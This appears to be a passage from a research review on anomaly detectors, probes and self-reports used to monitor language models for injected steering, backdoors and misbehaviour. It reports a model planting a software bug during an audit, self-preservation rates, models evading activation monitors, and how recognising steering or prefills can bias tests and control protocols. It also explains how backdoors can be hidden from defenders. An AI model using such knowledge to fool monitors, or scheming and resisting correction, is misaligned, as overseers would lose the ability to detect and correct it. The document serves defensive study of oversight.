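The cascades suggest a use for signals that would be too unreliable alone. A detector with a 1% false positive rate is a poor basis for blocking conversations, but a reasonable way to choose which 1% a monitor that uses more compute should read. A person would then see only the conversations that both flag. Feng and colleagues similarly propose that the system could respond to an outlier alarm by blocking the reply or sending the conversation to the developer for review. Reviewers could then add the harmless cases to the reference data, as with the Swahili conversations.

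A second signal helps more when it makes different mistakes from the first. In the example with a million transcripts, suppose a second detector also has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and its errors are independent. Requiring both detectors to raise an alarm leaves 81 true alarms and 100 false ones, so 45% of the alarms are real. If the second detector instead flags half of the normal transcripts that the first flagged, perhaps because the same strange prompts trigger both, about 5,000 false alarms remain and only 1.6% of the alarms are real.

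Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and an external classifier agreed less than those of two external classifiers, and that the probe and classifier worked better together. An internal anomaly signal might similarly help a text monitor, since an injection can leave the text looking normal. The signal seems less likely to correct an outlier score's mistakes on forceful prompts, because those prompts also lead models to report injections.

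Detectors are more promising for testing before release, because auditors can look where anomalies are common. If 100 of 1,000 test transcripts contain an anomaly, the detector that was nearly useless on a million ordinary transcripts gives 90 true alarms and 9 false ones. Auditors can also spend longer on each case. Gurnee and colleagues applied their lens to transcripts from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, including one in which the model failed to find a software bug and decided to plant one. "Panic" appeared in the lens as the model changed its plan, and "fake" appeared before the model wrote anything about deception. An auditor could use such words to decide which part of a long transcript to read closely, then check the code and the log to see what the model did.

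The lack of an alarm should count for less than an alarm. Suppose Gemma never raises false alarms, and an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has injected a concept into it. Since Gemma reports only about 38% of injections, a "no" lowers that chance to just over 6%. Overseers should therefore also review a random sample of conversations that raised no alarm, which is the only way to estimate how many anomalies the detectors miss.

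Macar and colleagues suggest that reliable self-reports could help people diagnose unfamiliar inputs or unexpected tool use. They also warn that training a model to report more could make false reports more convincing. They advise developers to treat self-reports in safety-critical settings as "an auxiliary signal rather than an authority", and to check whether any method that increases reporting also weakens refusals. A model's statement that someone has altered its activations could be reason enough to save the activations and compare the weights with a trusted copy, but not to conclude that someone tampered with the model unless one of those checks supports it.

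## Whether the signals can be acted on or defeated

A model that detects an alteration might act on it as well as report it. This matters for safety tests because testers often change a model's activations or write text in its name and assume the model can't detect this.

### When a model notices a safety test

Some tests try to remove evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for example, finds a direction for evaluation awareness in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, and steers the models towards or away from it. The steering method is the same kind that Fonseca Rivera and Africa used when they trained models to report steering, so a model trained this way might notice the test.

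A model that notices it is being steered could bias a safety test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of trials when it believes a situation is real and in 2% when it recognises a test. Steering that removes this recognition should reveal the 10% rate. But if the model notices the steering in 30% of trials and takes it as a sign of a test, the measured rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2% = 7.6%, and the tester underestimates how often the model would misbehave in real situations.

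In the experiments described so far, no model behaved better because it noticed steering, and the models trained to detect steering resisted it less. Fonseca Rivera and Africa still expect steering-based tests to have a "limited window of reliability", since four passes through their training data were enough to teach a model to detect steering.

A more immediate problem is that steering can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to awareness. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) steered a Qwen model towards and away from evaluation awareness. The measured rate of self-preservation fell from 33.2% without steering to 22.4% in one direction and 27.0% in the other. If steering worked only by changing awareness, the rate should have risen in one direction and fallen in the other. A general disturbance to the model would explain the result better. So would chance,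 because this model's results varied a lot. A tester who had tried only one direction could easily have attributed the change to awareness.

The reversed vector is therefore a useful control, as is a random vector of the same length. After a test, testers can also copy the conversation and ask the model in the copy whether it was steered. They can ask the same question after unsteered trials to measure false alarms. A "no" answer is weak evidence that the model did not detect the steering.

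Tests that insert text have a similar weakness. A misalignment-continuation test gives the model a transcript in which the assistant has started to misbehave, and checks whether the model carries on. A model that would continue its own misbehaviour might stop in the test because it detects that it didn't write the earlier turns, which would make it look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues raise the same concern about control protocols, which edit or replace the output of a model that its developers don't trust. A model that detects the edits gains information about the protocol.

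The results show that models can sometimes recognise inserted text (prefills), but not how much this distorts a test. In one hand-picked example, Claude Opus 4.5 received a conversation in which the assistant boasted of identity theft. It refused to continue and wrote that it would not actually say such things, but it might have refused even if it had written them itself. Across models and types of insertion, accuracy at detecting prefills correlated at only 0.08 with how often models reverted to their usual answer, so a high detection rate doesn't by itself invalidate a test.

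Detection also depends on the kind of transcript. Opus 4.5 was most accurate on coding transcripts and near chance on chat logs, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Testers therefore need to measure detection on the same kind of transcript the test uses. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting detection and resistance separately and making prefills more realistic. Imitating the model's own style and removing stray formatting tags should help.

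### Resistance to helpful steering

Developers may also want to steer models in deployment. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic announced that it would limit the model's help with developing frontier AI in a narrow set of cases, without telling the user. The methods included modified prompts and steering vectors. Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours, but the example shows that resistance to steering isn't always desirable, because a model that resisted all steering would have weakened this safeguard.

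The network receives only the sum h + αv, which does not show who added the vector or why. A component that cancels three quarters of any unexpected push would reduce an attacker's push from 4 to 1, and would do the same to a developer's push towards honesty. McKenzie and colleagues warn that resistance could interfere with techniques such as Inference-Time Intervention, which steers models towards truthful answers.

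A model could treat the two differently by judging their effects, for instance by abandoning a harmful reply when it notices that it is writing one. But this would depend on the model's values, and a model with bad values might resist steering meant to correct them.

Nobody knows yet how far this resistance extends to steering that matters for safety, because McKenzie and colleagues steered only towards irrelevant topics. The resistance also appeared mainly within a narrow range of steering strengths. When they tried ten strengths on Llama 3.3 70B, the model restarted most often slightly below the usual strength, and stronger steering made its text degenerate into repetition. McKenzie and colleagues also suggest that developers could use prompts to suppress self-correction where they want steering to work, just as other prompts increase it.

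### Failures without an adversary

A detector can fail even when nobody tries to defeat it. Models trained to report steering have trouble with unfamiliar directions and misleading text, as described earlier, and also with injections at early layers. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained and tested Gemma with injections a quarter of the way through the network, it reported an injection on every trial that had none. It worked well with injections from the halfway point onwards.

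Developers also change their models after fitting a detector. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B for four tasks, such as recognising harmful requests or personal information. He then froze the probes and updated the models in twelve ways. Some updates quantized the model, which means storing its weights less precisely to save memory. Others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding a small trainable change to its weights, or QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model.

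| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.9% of cases | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The task made a large difference. Across all the updates, there was a drop of at least 0.05 in 57% of the cases for personal information, compared with 8% of those for a probe that separates unsafe requests from similar safe ones.

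In most cases the information remained, but in a different direction. Suppose a probe measures the first entry of a vector, and harmful prompts produce (3, 0) while harmless ones produce (0, 0). If fine-tuning changes the vector for harmful prompts to (0, 3), the old probe scores both kinds 0, although a new probe could easily separate them. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance.

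Duan tested supervised probes, not outlier scores, but a Mahalanobis distance could be even more fragile because it adds up changes in every direction. In the earlier example with 5,120 dimensions, assuming uncorrelated entries, an update that shifts each entry by 0.2 standard deviations would add about 205 to the average squared distance. A threshold that flagged 1% of normal inputs before the update would then flag more than a third of them.

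A probe can also keep ranking cases correctly while raising more false alarms. Suppose harmless prompts score 1, 2 and 3, harmful ones score 5 and 6, and the probe flags scores of 4 or more. If an update adds 2 to every score, every harmful prompt still scores above every harmless one, so the AUROC stays at 1. But the probe now flags two of the three harmless prompts.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that updating a public model can change the false positive rate of a probe that is left unchanged. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would mean about 141,000 more false alarms per million normal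 conversations. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. Increases were more common in one group of updates than in the other, but the researchers also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the kind of update may not be the cause.

Reference data can also become outdated without any change to the model, as in the earlier example of harmless conversations in Swahili.

### Training that rewards the absence of a signal

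Models have learned to evade activation monitors and lower their anomaly scores when trained to do so. The same problem can arise without an attacker. If training penalises a model whenever a detector raises an alarm, the model can avoid the penalty equally well by no longer misbehaving or by misbehaving in a way the detector misses.

Suppose a model gives 100 bad replies in a test and a detector flags 90. After the developer trains the model against the detector, the detector flags none. The model may now give no bad replies, or it may give 60 that the detector misses. The alarm count is zero in both cases, so the developer can no longer use it to tell them apart. Fonseca Rivera and Africa describe a broader principle that training on interpretability signals makes them less useful.

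Weaker forms of the same pressure are harder to avoid. A developer who trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alarms is also selecting against alarms, though with far fewer chances to find a version that merely hides the problem. Training can also suppress a signal unintentionally, as may have happened when models learned to deny having thoughts and so reported fewer injections.

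The obvious precaution is to use a detector for monitoring but not for training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 mentions a similar practice, "refraining from training on the model's chain of thought", which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The same argument applies equally to activation monitors, but the statement doesn't cover them. The drawback is that a developer who uses a detector to find a problem in the model will want to fix it. Retraining on independently checked examples of the problem is less likely to make the detector unreliable than using the detector's score as a penalty. A second detector that played no part in finding the examples can help check the result.

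### What a defender can achieve in theory

These experiments can't show whether a better detector would succeed where current ones fail. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues address this question mathematically for backdoors in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). Their defender has the full description of a model and must decide whether the model's current input is a trigger. They chose this task because other researchers had constructed backdoors that no efficient defender can find by inspecting the model alone.

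The game uses functions that answer 0 or 1 and proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability ½, and must say which.

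The random trigger is essential. An attacker who could choose it would take two equally ordinary functions that disagree on a single input, call one the original and the other backdoored, and use that input as the trigger. The defender would have no basis for telling which one was backdoored.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning depends on ε and on the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For example, functions that output 1 inside some interval on a line and 0 outside it have a VC dimension of 2, because they can produce all four patterns on two points but can't output 1 on the outer two of three points and 0 on the middle one. For neural networks, the VC dimension is roughly similar to the number of parameters, according to the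 Alignment Research Center's summary, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

Up to a constant c, the result is

best chance of winning = max(½, 1 − c × VC dimension × ε)

The defender can be almost certain of winning only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, so a rarer backdoor is easier to detect.

The defender collects random inputs with the suspect function's outputs, trains a new function on them, and repeats this many times with new samples. If most of the new functions disagree with the suspect function on the input being checked, the defender rejects that input. This works when the backdoor affects few inputs, because most samples then contain none of them and the new functions learn the original behaviour.

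For example, let ε be one in a million and let each sample contain 200,000 inputs. About 82% of samples then contain no altered answer. With a VC dimension of 1,000, the best learning methods err on at most about 1,000/200,000 = 0.5% of ordinary inputs, so the vote is reliable. With a VC dimension of a million, the same bound is 500%, which is too high to guarantee anything. Larger samples would lower the error bound but would also contain more altered answers.

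Defence is harder when the defender has realistic computing power. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, there is also an efficient defence for that class. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for Boolean circuits of moderate size. ARC describes these circuits as essentially as expressive as neural networks. In their proof, the attacker changes a circuit's answer on one input and then scrambles the circuit so that its description doesn't reveal the change.

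Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree produces its output by following a path of yes-or-no questions, and only about one in a billion uniformly random inputs reaches any particular endpoint 30 questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs therefore has to use a long path in either the original tree or the altered one. The defender can reject inputs that take unusually long paths, which requires no training and takes about as long as running the tree once.

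Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its answer. It resembles an internal anomaly detector, but they also show how such a method can fail. They construct a formula with a backdoor on a single input, in which every component receives each possible combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time. A monitor that checks the components one by one would find nothing unusual on the trigger. The rare event becomes visible only after someone rewrites the formula in an equivalent form. A network's features might likewise look normal individually while their combination is highly unusual.

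### What the theory leaves open for language models

The positive result depends on a random trigger, and real attackers can choose theirs. Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while cues suggest that it is in training and badly otherwise. In that case no attacker is involved, and the trigger depends on the model's own reasoning. ARC doubts that learning a new model from samples would help, since the new model could become deceptive for the same reasons as the old one. The exact strategy also takes exponential time. Bounds based on VC dimension are known to be loose for neural networks, so the formula can't give a safe trigger frequency for a particular language model.

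The negative result concerns the worst case, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce a cryptographically scrambled circuit. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through training data don't fall under that worst case when the defender can inspect the model. This would remove one theoretical obstacle but wouldn't guarantee that any current detector works. ARC points out that trained networks are already hard for people to understand, so a backdoor might be well hidden without cryptography. But a developer can observe the whole training process, which the defender in the game can't. The scrambled backdoor would be easy to detect with the attacker's secret key, and training records might help in a similar way.

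### Safeguards that researchers have tested

The best-tested safeguards address model updates. To repair a probe without new labels, Duan ran the same prompts through the old and updated models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped activations. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70. This standard is fairly lenient, but many results were much better than it required. The AUROC of the probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs of prompts made the probes worse.

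This repair restores the ranking, but the old threshold may still give the wrong false positive rate. Shire and Kim tested two kinds of map, counting a failure when the rate at the old threshold was not within a factor of 1.5 of its target. One kind failed in all 27 cases and the other in 13. Setting a new threshold worked better. When they scored known harmless prompts with the updated model and moved the threshold to flag 1% of them, the average false positive rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

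Developers can also find out which updates need attention. Shire and Kim estimated the false positive rate after an update from the mean and spread of the scores on stored harmless prompts. This estimate flagged 91.8% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 89.8% of the others. A rule based on changes in AUROC flagged only 1.9% of the cases with such a shift. A general test for any change in the scores flagged more of them than the estimate did, but cleared only 54.3% of the others.

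All of these repairs need prompts that are reliably harmless and resemble current use. A new threshold can't restore detection that the probe has lost, because harmless prompts show only how often it raises false alarms. To measure how many harmful prompts the probe still catches, a developer has to keep a labelled set of them and rerun the probe on it after each update.
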